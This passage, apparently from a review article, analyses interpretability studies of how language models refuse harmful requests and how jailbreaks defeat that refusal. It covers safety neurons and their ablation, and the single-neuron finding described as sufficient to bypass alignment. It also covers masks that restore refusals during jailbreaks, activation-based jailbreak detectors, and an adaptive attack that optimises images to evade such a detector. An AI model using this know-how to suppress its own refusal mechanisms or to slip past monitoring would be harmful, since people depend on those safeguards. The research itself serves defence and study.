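Zhao, Ke and Huang (2026), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, also tuned a small set of units, but chose them by comparing harmful with harmless prompts. They scored each MLP neuron by

c_i = a_i × ‖r_i‖,

where a_i is its activation and ‖r_i‖ is the length of its column. This takes into account that a moderately active neuron with a long column can add more to the residual stream than a very active one with a short column, which Chen and colleagues' change score does not. In each layer, the researchers took the top 2.5% of neurons on harmful prompts and removed any that were also in the top 2.5% on harmless ones. Without this subtraction, interventions on the neurons damaged the models' general abilities.

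Subtracting one list from another removes any neuron that appears on both, even if it is far more active on harmful prompts. The score as written is also signed, so a gated neuron with a strongly negative activation would rank near the bottom, no matter how much it contributed.

To interpret the remaining neurons in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, Zhao, Ke and Huang summed the outputs of the neurons in each layer and decoded the total into words. From about the tenth layer on, harmful prompts gave words such as "Impossible" and "Cannot", and harmless prompts gave words such as "Answer" and "Execute". Chen and colleagues found no such words in individual columns, but the two results are compatible because many columns can each contain a small component that favours refusal words and a larger one unrelated to refusal. In a sum, the shared component grows and the unrelated ones partly cancel.

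Their defence, SafeTuning, trains only the selected neurons and the weights that feed them, on 300 harmful requests paired with refusals. They tested it on 100 other harmful requests with four attacks: GCG, PAIR, AIM (a fixed role-play prompt), and a template with a suffix found by random search.

| Attack | Vicuna before | Vicuna after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 33% | 0% | 10% | 1% |
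| PAIR | 66% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Random search | 95% | 13% | 69% | 1% |
| AIM | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SafeTuning beat four other defences overall. Zhao, Ke and Huang report almost no loss of usefulness, but Vicuna's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 61.5% to 54.1%. They counted an attack as successful if the first 32 tokens of the reply contained no refusal phrase, so the success rates mostly measure how replies begin.

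### Neurons that choose the wording of a refusal

The neurons in *Perturbation Probing* affect the beginning of the reply by design. The method starts from the gap between the scores of refusal words such as "Sorry" and those of compliant words such as "Sure", just before the model writes its first token. The researchers swap adjacent letters in the key words of a harmful request, which a person can still read but which disrupts the model's recognition of the words. They then rank each MLP neuron by the product

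I_n = c_n × Δa_n,

where Δa_n is the change in its activation and c_n measures how strongly its column favours refusal words over compliant ones. A neuron needs both factors to rank highly. If it reacts strongly to the swapped letters but writes nothing relevant to refusal, the product is small.

In Qwen3-4B, the top 50 neurons all lie in the last fifth of the layers; 22 promote refusal words and 28 suppress compliant ones. Copying these neurons' activations from harmful requests into runs on six harmless requests made the model refuse all six. It also reproduced 89.5% of the difference in the word gap, so the neurons are close to sufficient for starting a refusal.

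When the researchers switched off the 50 neurons, the model replaced its stock refusal on 57% of the 520 test prompts with a warning that the request was illegal or harmful. These warnings persisted when they switched off 500. They conclude that safety training adds a thin layer of standard refusals on top of a sturdier tendency to warn, which the model acquired in pre-training. In a smaller test in the same paper, they counted most altered replies as compliance, but they examined at most 60 tokens of each. A reply that starts by engaging with the request and then warns against it could be counted as either compliance or a warning.

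Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes in its published summary of the work that refusal "lives in a thin template layer". That description fits the stock phrases, but the summary leaves out that the altered replies gave almost no harmful help. This finding makes the model's safety look considerably less fragile.

A neuron's high rank under this method is weak evidence that it influences a behaviour unless an intervention confirms it. The researchers also applied the method to six behaviours that safety training does not oppose, including recalling facts and recognising mathematics. It found 50 high-ranking neurons for each, but switching them off in Qwen3-4B had no effect on the behaviour. For refusal, the influence of the top 50 neurons was strongest in Qwen3-4B, weaker in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and absent in Gemma-2-9B.

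### Why the shares and places differ

| Study | Unit | Selection rule | Share selected | Layers | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neuron | largest change during safety training | 2.9–5.7% of neurons | mostly deep; first and last in Gemma | patching into a model without safety training |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | row or column of any weight matrix | important on every harmful request | under 1% of parameters | early, mostly attention | disabling them; tuning only them |
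| Zhao, Ke and Huang | MLP neuron | in the top group on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones | less than the top 2.5–3% of each layer | middle to late | tuning only them |
| *Perturbation Probing* | MLP neuron | reacts to altered key words and writes towards or against refusal | 0.014% of neurons | last fifth | disabling them; patching into harmless requests |

The share of neurons reported depends partly on the researchers' choices. Chen and colleagues chose 20,000 neurons because that many restored most of the safety performance. The figure of 50 in *Perturbation Probing* comes from a curve that began to flatten at about 37 neurons, but on a larger set of prompts the effect kept growing up to 200. The two numbers also measure different things. Starting a refusal requires favouring a few words at one position, whereas writing a safe reply may require many choices over a hundred tokens,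 so it is unsurprising that the second task involves 400 times as many neurons.

The places differ partly because three of the four searches considered only MLP neurons and so could not have found anything in attention. *Perturbation Probing* suggests they may have missed something important. It compared the weights of base and instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B and found that every change large enough to register was in attention. The paper proposes that safety training redirects signals through existing MLP neurons. Chen and colleagues' models could not have learned this way, because their training did not change attention weights.

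The studies may also have found different stages of one process. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) describes three such stages in six models. The experiments used pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" versus "model". Some attention heads, mainly in early and middle layers, focus on the harmful word. MLP neurons later in the model then strengthen the signal, and a second group of attention heads turns it into a refusal. Attention has to come first because MLP neurons cannot read other tokens.

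To test whether detection heads influence refusal heads, Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' output between the harmful and neutral prompts. In five models, putting the neutral output into the harmful run removed 20% to 35% of the difference in the refusal heads' output between the two prompts, and the reverse swap produced 39% to 71% of it. In Llama 3, the effects were much smaller, at 1% and 18%. Detection heads therefore influence refusal heads in most of these models, but much of the signal reaches the refusal heads by other routes.

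On this account, the early attention units that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found would belong to the detection stage, and the late neurons in *Perturbation Probing* would produce the refusal. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running all four selection rules on one model and comparing the units they select.

### A single neuron as a detector of harm

Studying large sets of neurons leaves open how much information any one neuron carries about a request. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) measured individual MLP neurons in seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. It tested one neuron per model on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with safe prompts designed to look harmful. Each neuron's score was its most extreme activation on the tokens that follow the user's instruction.

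| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught | Flagged prompts that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.969 | 95.0% | 84.8% |
| One neuron in Qwen3-32B | 0.906 | 77.0% | 84.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, a dedicated classifier | 0.975 | 83.4% | 94.9% |

The Llama neuron ranks prompts almost as well as a separate model with eight billion parameters. It catches more harmful prompts and raises more false alarms. The researchers chose the neurons' thresholds to give the best results on this test, so the last two columns slightly overstate the neurons' performance. The weakest neuron, in Qwen3-1.7B, had an AUROC of 0.853.

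These neurons respond to more than alarming words. The one in Llama-3.1-8B was active on a request about murdering someone, but not on a question about where to find a murder of crows. In four of the five Qwen models, the neuron signals harm with a negative activation, so a search for the highest activations would miss it.

Single coordinates of the residual stream were much worse than single neurons at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts. Kazemi and colleagues ranked the coordinates with the same formula they had used for neurons. For the top-ranked coordinates, the values for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped almost completely in Qwen3-8B and separated only partly in Llama-3.1-8B. Linsefors's view of superposition predicts this pattern, in which a signal is concentrated in a neuron but mixed across coordinates. However, the formula selects for influence on refusal as well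 as separation, so some other coordinate might separate the prompts better. The comparison also concerns harmful requests, so it may not carry over to the jailbreak signal.

The neurons respond to harmful requests even before safety training. In the base versions of four Qwen3 models, the same neuron already separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones. In three of the four, it was active on the harmful words in the base model and on the tokens after the instruction in the trained model. Kazemi and colleagues infer that safety training changes when an existing neuron is active and connects it to refusal. Zhou and colleagues' finding that whole-layer classifiers performed equally well on base models is consistent with this.

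On ordinary text, the neurons activate most strongly on narrower kinds of content. Several respond most to sexually explicit or age-restricted material, and one of these activates most strongly with the opposite sign on warnings and disclaimers. In the largest Llama model, the neuron responds to language about organised crime. The neurons seem to track content that people restrict, which overlaps well with the harmful requests in benchmarks but may not cover every type of harm. *Perturbation Probing* found a similar limit for refusal neurons. Only 66% of the neurons on its list for requests about suicide were also on its general list, and the most important neuron on the general list was missing from the suicide list.

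### Control without exclusive storage

Kazemi and colleagues also report that intervening on a single neuron can be enough to control whether a model refuses. They call such a neuron "sufficient" and found three in Qwen3-14B. Compared with copying activations from a jailbreak run into a plain one, this intervention comes closer to testing whether the model's refusal depends on the neuron.

There are at least two ordinary ways for three neurons to each control the same behaviour. One is a chain, in which an early neuron responds to harm, a middle one passes the signal on and a late one promotes refusal. Blocking any one of them would then stop the refusal, even though none contains the whole mechanism.

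The other is a sum, in which many neurons each supply part of the signal. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the total is above 9.5. Removing any one of them lowers the total to 9, and the model no longer refuses. All ten pass the test of control, yet each supplies only a tenth of the signal, and a probe could still read the signal from the other nine. If the threshold were 5 instead, removing one neuron would change nothing. An experimenter could then stop the refusal with a single neuron only by changing it by more than its normal contribution, and success would be even weaker evidence of what that neuron usually does.

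Showing that a neuron controls a model's reply doesn't show that it stores the information the reply depends on, just as a light switch controls a lamp without producing electricity. To show that it does, researchers would need to show that the information disappears from the rest of the model when the neuron is switched off, or at least that a probe on all the other neurons performs much worse.

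Results from Qwen3-4B are direct evidence against a single location for refusal. Kazemi and colleagues searched only the first two-thirds of each model's layers, while the 50 neurons in *Perturbation Probing* are in the last fifth. The two searches therefore found no neurons in common, yet the neurons from each can influence refusal. The earlier neuron probably affects the decision to refuse and the later ones the wording, which would make them steps in one process. Similarly, removing any one of several refusal directions can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

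### What these neurons leave unexplained

All of these studies select units using plain harmful requests, so they explain how a model comes to refuse. A jailbreak could act on the same neurons, for example by keeping a harm-detecting neuron inactive. It could also leave that neuron active and interrupt its signal later in the model, or strengthen a competing signal in favour of answering. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal stays high under some jailbreaks, which suggests that the neurons that recognise harm sometimes work normally when an attack succeeds.

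The tuned models in both studies by Zhao and co-workers resist several attacks, but this doesn't show how those attacks worked before tuning. Tuning may strengthen a model's refusal signal enough to outweigh a jailbreak's effect, even if the jailbreak acts on other neurons.

To test more directly how much safety neurons alone can protect a model, Chu and colleagues strengthened the top 1% without any training. They measured how often six models replied safely to two attacks, GCG and ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM uses a language model trained to write jailbreaks.

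| Model | GCG, original | GCG, neurons strengthened | ADV-LLM, original | ADV-LLM, neurons strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 96% | 14% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 66% | 9% | 12% |
| Guanaco 7B | 6% | 22% | 10% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27% | 88% | 3% | 41% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53% | 91% | 8% | 42% |

Strengthening the neurons helped against both attacks, but ADV-LLM still succeeded more than half the time on every model. When the detection and refusal heads were strengthened as well, Llama 2's safety rate against ADV-LLM rose to 99%, but Qwen3's was only 29%, lower than with the neurons alone. The attack either bypasses these neurons or suppresses them more than the strengthening can offset, and the safety rates are consistent with both explanations. Finding out which is right requires recording neurons during successful jailbreaks or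 using attacks to select the neurons from the start, as in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, which reports a group of neurons that several attack strategies exploit.

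## Neurons selected on successful jailbreaks

Gan and colleagues looked for the units in a layer that, when switched off during a successful jailbreak, make the model likely to begin its reply with "Sorry". They reason that neurons selected on plain harmful requests explain why a model refuses, while these units should explain how an attack gets past the refusal. The study is the most direct test so far of whether a few units carry the jailbreak signal.

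### How the search works

The search handles one layer at a time.

1. Run a successful jailbreak and take the layer's output o, a vector at every token.
2. Give each entry j of that vector a mask value m_j between 0 and 1, and pass (1 − m) ⊙ o to the next layer in place of o. A mask value of 1 sets the entry to zero, and a value of 0 leaves it alone. The same mask applies at every token, including those that represent the image.
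3. Adjust the mask over 200 rounds to minimise

λ Σ_j m_j − ln p("Sorry"),

where p("Sorry") is the probability that the reply starts with that word and λ is 0.1.

4. Keep the entries whose mask value ends up above a threshold τ, which is 0.4 for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and 0.2 for Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro.

The first term of the formula penalises every entry that the mask switches off, so λ helps determine how many units the search finds. Raising the probability of "Sorry" from 0.001 to 0.2 lowers the second term by ln 200, or about 5.3. That reduction offsets the penalty for at most 53 fully masked entries at λ = 0.1, and for about ten at λ = 0.5. Gan and colleagues found fewer units as they raised λ, and at values of 0.1 and above the set was below 2% of the total in every model. The small number of JailNeurons is therefore partly a result of the chosen penalty.

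The formula covers a single jailbreak, but the results use one set of neurons per layer for a whole collection of attacks. The paper does not explain how it combines the prompts.

A layer's output is the residual stream, so these units are residual-stream coordinates, although the paper calls them MLP neurons in one passage. Zeroing a coordinate deletes everything that this layer and the earlier ones have written to it. For LLaVA-NeXT-8B, the sets contain between 0.93% and 1.81% of a layer's units. Its language model is Llama 3 8B, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the width of that model's residual stream as 4,096. The sets therefore contain 38 to 74 coordinates per layer, or about 414 over the seven layers that Gan and colleagues measured. If the units were MLP neurons, the same percentages of the 14,336 in a block would give 133 to 259 per layer.

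### What happens when the coordinates are zero

Gan and colleagues tested the selected coordinates by switching them off, one layer at a time, on 500 JailBreakV attacks that had succeeded. They compared this with switching off the same number of random coordinates, or five times as many. The table shows the average probability of "Sorry" as the first word, across seven layers from the 1st to the 25th.

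| Coordinates switched off | Janus-Pro | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most 0.001 | at most 0.001 |
| JailNeurons | 0.20–0.21 | 0.25–0.46 |
| Random, same number | at most 0.001 | at most 0.001 |
| Random, five times as many | at most 0.001 | at most 0.005 |

The effect is large, and the random sets show that the model does not start apologising whenever something disturbs it. But the experiment measures the quantity that the search was designed to increase, and the paper does not say whether any of the 500 attacks were used in the search.

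A set of coordinates chosen by optimisation would beat random sets even in a model where no coordinate is special. Suppose that zeroing any one of 4,096 coordinates changes the score for "Sorry" by a random amount, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that the changes add up. Zeroing the 74 most favourable coordinates would then raise the score by about 182. Zeroing 74 random coordinates would typically change it by only 8.6 in either direction, because most of the effects cancel, and zeroing 370 random coordinates would change it by about 19. The selected set would therefore have almost ten times the effect of a random set five times its size. A fairer comparison would be with another optimised mask, such as one trained to produce an arbitrary word.

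The first word of a reply is also an unreliable sign of refusal. Under the AutoDAN attack, He and colleagues saw Llama 2 start with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. The measure can miss refusals too, since it ignores replies that begin "I cannot". Gan and colleagues do not report how the complete replies changed, so it is unclear how many jailbreaks the masks stopped.

The averages do not show how individual prompts behaved. A value of 0.20 could mean that every attack had a one-in-five chance of producing "Sorry", or that one attack in five almost certainly produced it and the rest were unaffected. For Janus-Pro, the average was 0.20 or 0.21 at all seven layers. This may be because roughly the same fifth of the prompts flipped at each layer, but confirming that would require results for individual prompts.

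Neither the search nor this test includes harmless prompts. The search could well select a coordinate for the mask that makes "Sorry" less likely on every prompt, for instance because it favours direct answers. Switching that coordinate off might make the model apologise when someone asks for a recipe. To show that the coordinates are necessary for jailbreaks in particular, the researchers would have to apply the same mask to ordinary questions and find that the model still answers them.

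### Jailbreak coordinates or reversed refusal coordinates

Gan and colleagues describe JailNeurons as distinct from the "SafeNeurons" of earlier work, which explain ordinary refusals. They do not compare the two sets of neurons, and their method could select some of the same ones.

The mask can include coordinates that belong to the refusal signal. Suppose a coordinate pushes later layers toward refusal when it is positive and toward compliance when it is negative, and that it is +2 when the model refuses a plain harmful request and −2 when a jailbreak succeeds. Setting it to zero during the jailbreak moves it halfway back to its refusal value, which makes "Sorry" more likely, so the mask will tend to include it, even though the jailbreak has only reversed the refusal signal. If the jailbreak had instead brought the coordinate from +2 to 0, zeroing it would change nothing and the search would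 miss it.

The search can therefore find at least three kinds of coordinates: those that respond specifically to jailbreaks, refusal coordinates that a jailbreak has reversed, and those that make apologies less likely in general. Recording the selected coordinates on refused requests that contain no jailbreak would help tell them apart. A reversed refusal coordinate should have opposite signs on refused requests and successful jailbreaks, whereas a jailbreak-specific coordinate should respond little to refused requests.

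The layers at which masking worked also raise doubts about a specific jailbreak signal. In LLaVA, the masks had their largest effects at layers 1 and 5, with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.46, compared with 0.25 to 0.28 from layer 9 onwards. After one layer, the model has had little chance to combine the words and the image into a representation of an attack. A mask that early may work by changing how the model processes the prompt, for instance by obscuring the harmful text in an image or the instructions around it. The attack would then fail even though the mask had not removed a jailbreak signal.

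Gan and colleagues did not test sufficiency, so it is unknown whether these coordinates could weaken the refusal of a plain request.

### Detecting attacks from the selected coordinates

JailNeurons are mainly meant for detection. The detector takes their values from evenly spaced layers, every fifth in LLaVA and every third in Janus-Pro, and passes them to a linear SVM. Using layers at many depths worked better overall than using only the first layers, only the last ones, or those around layer 20, where earlier work had found the strongest safety signals.

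Gan and colleagues trained the main version on JailBreakV attacks and the harmless image questions of MM-Vet. They compared it with classifiers that used the same training data and layers but chose or compressed their inputs differently. The alternatives included principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which activations vary most, and SNIP, which scores units with a single gradient calculation. The table shows the results on LLaVA.

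| What the SVM reads | JailBreakV caught | FigStep caught | JAMLLM caught | MM-Vet flagged | MM-Bench flagged | Text prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailNeurons | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| All coordinates | 99.3% | 100% | 87.4% | 0% | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| PCA components | 98.1% | 100% | 77.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 62.6% |
| Units chosen by SNIP | 99.3% | 99.8% | 89.6% | 0% | 8.6% | 57.7% |

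All four versions detect the attacks they were trained on. FigStep is not really a new attack either, because JailBreakV includes images made with it. JAMLLM is the real test of transfer, and the JailNeurons version scores about five percentage points higher on it than the next best version.

Their larger advantage is on ordinary text prompts. All the harmless training prompts came with an image, and the other classifiers flagged about half of the harmless prompts without one. Coordinates that affect the reply may be less likely to encode incidental facts such as whether an image is present. If so, selecting coordinates by their effect on the reply removes some of the shortcuts that whole-layer probes learn.

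The comparison lacks a classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen coordinates. Seven layers of LLaVA contain 28,672 coordinates, while the training set has only about 320 attacks and 170 harmless prompts. With so many more inputs than examples, an SVM can easily overfit, and using almost any smaller set of coordinates might help. The poor results with PCA and SNIP suggest that having fewer inputs is not the whole explanation, but the evidence for selectivity is incomplete without the random baseline.

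The researchers also never trained a detector on the other 98% of the coordinates. The paper's section on the "necessity" of JailNeurons shows that they work better for detection than the alternatives, not that detection requires them. If a detector trained on the other coordinates also caught nearly every attack, the signal would be spread through the layer and JailNeurons would be a convenient sample of it. This is quite likely, because the PCA version compresses the whole layer without regard to which coordinates affect the reply, and it still scores nearly perfectly on familiar attacks.

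### When the detector fails

Training on a narrower attack made the detector much worse at catching other attacks. When Gan and colleagues trained it on FigStep instead of JailBreakV, the LLaVA version still caught every FigStep attack, but only 73.2% of JailBreakV and 52.4% of JAMLLM. In Janus-Pro the figures were 83.8% and 77.6%. Much of the transfer seems to come from the mixture of methods in JailBreakV, because selecting coordinates by masking did not by itself produce a general jailbreak detector.

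Results on the other models were mostly good. With JailBreakV as the training attack, the detector caught 100% of JAMLLM attacks on Qwen-VL, 94.5% on MiniGPT-4 and 85.3% on Janus-Pro. It wrongly flagged at most 4.5% of each of the three harmless sets, except that the MiniGPT-4 version flagged 9.2% of MM-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

The method is less robust to the threshold τ than Gan and colleagues claim. On Janus-Pro, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the detection of JAMLLM from 85.3% to 61.9% and raised false alarms on text prompts from 4.4% to 15.3%. The thresholds they used for LLaVA and Janus-Pro are the ones that performed best across the six test sets, including the attacks and harmless prompts meant to be unseen. The reported results therefore somewhat overstate how well the method would work on new data.

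Very short lists also did badly. At λ = 0.5, accuracy on ordinary text prompts fell to 73% in LLaVA, compared with over 94% at λ = 0.1. Gan and colleagues suspect that too few coordinates remained to hold the necessary information.

The detector's false alarms suggest that it relies partly on harmfulness. It sometimes flagged harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as a request to list key events of the Second World War. On OR-Bench, a collection of mostly safe prompts that models tend to refuse, it flagged 39% with LLaVA and 28% with Janus-Pro. On the similar benchmark XSTest, it flagged 17% and 9%. Gan and colleagues regard these as stress tests that give little indication of everyday performance, which is reasonable for judging the product. The errors still matter for tracing the signal, because the detector learned to separate successful jailbreaks from harmless prompts, and harmfulness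 alone could often do that. Testing it on plain harmful requests that the models refuse would show whether it distinguishes jailbreaks from other harmful prompts.

Some of the detector's misses result from how Gan and colleagues defined a jailbreak. They counted an attack as successful if the model did not clearly refuse, so evasive but harmless replies counted too. The detector often classed the prompts that led to such replies as benign, which may be correct under a definition that requires a harmful answer.

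The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and optimises an image to keep the JailNeurons close to their original values while still bypassing the model's safeguards. The detector caught 90.3% of these attacks. This makes it less likely that jailbreaks can easily succeed without disturbing those neurons, although testing one attack procedure cannot rule it out. The detector is also fast, taking about one second for a FigStep prompt on LLaVA, compared with 12 seconds for the model to write a full reply.

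### Different attacks, overlapping sets

Gan and colleagues searched for JailNeurons separately on each attack and measured how much the resulting sets overlapped. If a model stored a jailbreak signal only in JailNeurons, searches with different attacks should find the same neurons. Each cell shows the share of the row's set that also appears in the column's set, for LLaVA and then Janus-Pro.

| Set found with | Also in the JailBreakV set | Also in the FigStep set | Also in the JAMLLM set |
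|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | — | 52%, 68% | 31%, 28% |
| FigStep | 96%, 98% | — | 26%, 18% |
| JAMLLM | 48%, 43% | 12%, 16% | — |

Two random sets, each containing 1% or 2% of the coordinates, would share only 1% or 2% of their members. The lowest overlap, 12%, is well above that. The FigStep set is almost entirely contained in the JailBreakV set, which the researchers attribute to the FigStep images in JailBreakV. This overlap suggests that the search gives fairly stable results when the data are similar. Stability was a problem for the sparse probes in the hallucination study. With a different type of attack, however, at least half of the list changes.

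The lists could overlap just because all the searches have the same target word. A coordinate that discourages "Sorry" on any prompt, jailbreak or not, could appear in every list.

Gan and colleagues next divided the LLaVA coordinates into those found only with JAMLLM, only with JailBreakV, and with both. They switched off each group under both attacks and again measured the probability of "Sorry". The ranges cover the same seven layers.

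| Coordinates switched off | On JAMLLM attacks | On JailBreakV attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Found only with JAMLLM | 0.35–0.44 | 0.04–0.11 |
| Found only with JailBreakV | 0.18–0.30 | 0.18–0.30 |
| Found with both | 0.31–0.42 | 0.09–0.28 |
| Random | at most 0.001 | at most 0.001 |

The second row is surprising because the search on JAMLLM had left these coordinates out, yet switching them off affected JAMLLM attacks about as much as the JailBreakV attacks used to select them. Gan and colleagues infer a shared core of jailbreak units, plus units specific to each dataset that still transfer to the other. The result also shows that no single set is responsible for the effect, since three non-overlapping groups each raised the probability of "Sorry" on JAMLLM from almost zero to at least 0.18. The search would omit coordinates that work because, once the mask has made "Sorry" likely enough, the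 penalty for adding another outweighs the gain.

These figures also suggest that the masks may have affected only some of the prompts. At layer 25 of LLaVA, switching off the whole JailBreakV set gave a probability of 0.28, close to the sum of the 0.18 and 0.09 that its two parts gave. If every prompt had responded in the same way, the two parts together should have had a much larger effect, because a model adds up scores before it turns them into probabilities. Starting from 0.001, two score increases that would separately raise the probability to 0.18 and 0.09 would together raise it to about 0.95. A simple explanation is that each part changes the outcome for a different minority of the prompts and leaves the rest as they were. In that case, most of the successful jailbreaks would still work under the mask.

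### A different word and a safer model

The choice of "Sorry" as the target also affects the list. Gan and colleagues repeated the search on Janus-Pro with "Unfortunately". In most layers, the two sets had an intersection over union (shared members divided by all distinct members) above 0.5. Two lists of 60 coordinates reach 0.5 when they share 40, so up to a third of each list could depend on the choice of refusal word. Detection of the familiar attacks hardly changed, but accuracy on ordinary text prompts dropped from 95.6% to 72.2%. The researchers suggest that "sorry" is the more typical refusal word and reveals more information about jailbreaks. Targeting a particular word also means that a mask can succeed by affecting the choice between apologetic words, at a point where refusal may already be determined.

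They then examined how further training changes the sets of selected neurons. They trained one version of LLaVA-NeXT-8B to locate items on computer screens and another to refuse FigStep attacks, then searched each version for such neurons using JailBreakV.

| Layer | Original model | Trained on screen tasks | Trained for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 66 | 38 |
| 5 | 72 | 68 | 32 |
| 9 | 58 | 70 | 32 |
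| 13 | 72 | 72 | 28 |
| 17 | 50 | 50 | 26 |
| 21 | 38 | 42 | 22 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

The counts are converted from the published percentages, assuming 4,096 coordinates per layer. Training on screen tasks left the total about the same, while safety training reduced it from 414 to 208. In both cases, roughly 80% or more of the coordinates in the new set were also in the original set. This is good evidence that the search does not return an arbitrary list each time, at least among closely related models.

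The set of JailNeurons could shrink after safety training even if no coordinate changed its function, so its halving doesn't show that the training repaired half of them. Suppose that safety training raises the initial probability of "Sorry" on these attacks from 0.001 to 0.01. Reaching 0.2 then lowers the second term of the search formula by only ln 20, or 3.0, which can offset at most 30 fully masked coordinates instead of 53. The search would stop earlier because the model was already closer to refusing. To tell whether this or repair explains the smaller set, the researchers could switch off the original set in the safety-trained model and check whether the coordinates that dropped off the list still make a difference.

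### Neurons that reverse under attack

*NeuroBreak* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a related study, presents a visual tool for examining jailbreaks in text-only models. It works with true MLP neurons and includes both failed and successful attacks. Gan and one of his co-authors also worked on it. The examples use Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five attack types: human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, GCG and TAP, which repeatedly rewrites a request.

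NeuroBreak starts from refusals. It pairs jailbreak prompts with safe replies and scores every row w_i of the model's weight matrices by

I_i = Σ_k |w_ik × ∂L/∂w_ik|,

where L measures how badly the model predicts the final token. A row scores high if small relative changes to its weights would affect that prediction. By default, the tool keeps the top 1% and removes any row that is also in the top 1% for ordinary instructions. Zhang and colleagues call the remainder dedicated safety neurons. They present it as a priority list for interventions, not a complete account of the model's safety.

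This selection rule finds units that help a model resist an attack, while the rule for JailNeurons is meant to find units that help an attack succeed. NeuroBreak connects the two by following its neurons from failed attacks to successful ones. A linear probe trained on 3,600 attack prompts gives a "harmfulness" direction in each layer, and its accuracy is 76% in early layers and up to 93% in later ones. Since all the prompts are attacks, and successful ones lie further along this direction than failed ones, the direction probably reflects whether the model will comply more than whether the request is harmful.

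The tool then computes two quantities for each MLP neuron. The first is whether the neuron's fixed column in W_down points along the harmfulness direction or against it, which the researchers call its character. The other is its actual contribution on a given prompt,

A_i = h_i × (column i · w) / ‖w‖,

where h_i is the neuron's activation and w is the harmfulness direction. The column is fixed, so A_i can change sign only if the activation does. Suppose the column has a component of 0.2 along the direction. An activation of −3 contributes −0.6, which works against harm, and an activation of +3 contributes +0.6, which works towards it.

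In a case study, a security researcher used the tool to compare successful attacks with resisted ones and found neurons whose contributions had changed from benign to harmful. He called them reversal neurons. They are a concrete version of the reversed refusal coordinate described above. They are also this study's best candidates for neurons that an attack acts through.

To test the reversal neurons, he gave them and the earlier neurons linked to them more weight during safety training. The model resisted all five attack types better, but it also refused many more harmless requests. Emphasising reversal neurons with a harmful character gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests than emphasising those with a benign character.

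The comparison exaggerates the typical difference between successful and failed attacks, because the researcher chose successful attacks from the most harmful end of the range and failed ones from the safe end. The training result also does not show that the reversals caused the jailbreaks. Extra training on any well-connected neurons might have strengthened refusal, and the study does not compare the selected neurons with an equal number of random ones.

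Switching off neurons that opposed harm weakened the model's defences. Switching off those that pushed towards harm throughout the model also weakened them, though less. A second researcher attributed this to links between layers, through which some apparently harmful neurons help activate protective ones later on. The direction of a neuron's local push is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the reply. This also makes the reversal neurons harder to interpret, because they were classified by such local contributions.

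The researchers found signs that some types of attack share a mechanism. The neurons important for resisting AutoDAN mattered more for resisting human-written jailbreaks and GPTFuzz than for resisting TAP. The first three attacks add a template in front of the request, while TAP rewrites the request itself. This matches the partial overlap between JailNeurons and suggests that a search on one family of attacks will miss neurons that matter for another.

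In the final experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained only the selected neurons, about 0.2% of the model's parameters, and tested the result on new prompts made with the same five methods. With or without extra weight on reversal neurons, this gave better overall protection than RSN-Tune, an earlier method that also trains selected neurons. After training with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices, 16% of TAP attacks and 14% of GCG attacks still succeeded. Training the whole model gave low attack success rates but reduced its score on general tasks from 0.61 to 0.58. Selecting neurons seems useful for training a safer model, but the study does not test an unfamiliar attack, so it cannot show that the neurons belong to a general jailbreak mechanism.

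### Text, images and restoring a refusal

The JailNeurons study used attacks involving images, where localisation may be difficult. Li, Zhang, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for neurons behind refusal in ten vision-language models. They tested harmful text and harmful images separately, and repeated the search after switching off the neurons already found, since other parts of a model can take over a missing function. Refusal of harmful text depended heavily on about 88 neurons, less than 0.01% of the total, but they found no similarly small set for images. Safety information was concentrated in about five directions for text, but required at least 50 for images.

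These results are compatible with those for JailNeurons, because Li and colleagues looked for neurons that produce a refusal, while Gan and colleagues looked for coordinates that prevent one. A set of 38 to 74 coordinates also spans 38 to 74 dimensions, so it is not obviously more compact than the 50 or more directions that image safety requires. Still, the comparison suggests that a search for jailbreak neurons might produce a much shorter list for text attacks than for image attacks, and that the numbers from one should not be used for the other.

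*Tripwire* (2026) offers a way to make such lists more specific. It argues that existing neuron-level defences, which select neurons with a classifier, cannot separate safety neurons from those that matter for everything the model does. NeuroBreak tries to avoid this by subtracting neurons that are important for ordinary instructions. The JailNeurons search does not use a classifier, but it has a similar weakness because it never checks the selected neurons against harmless prompts.

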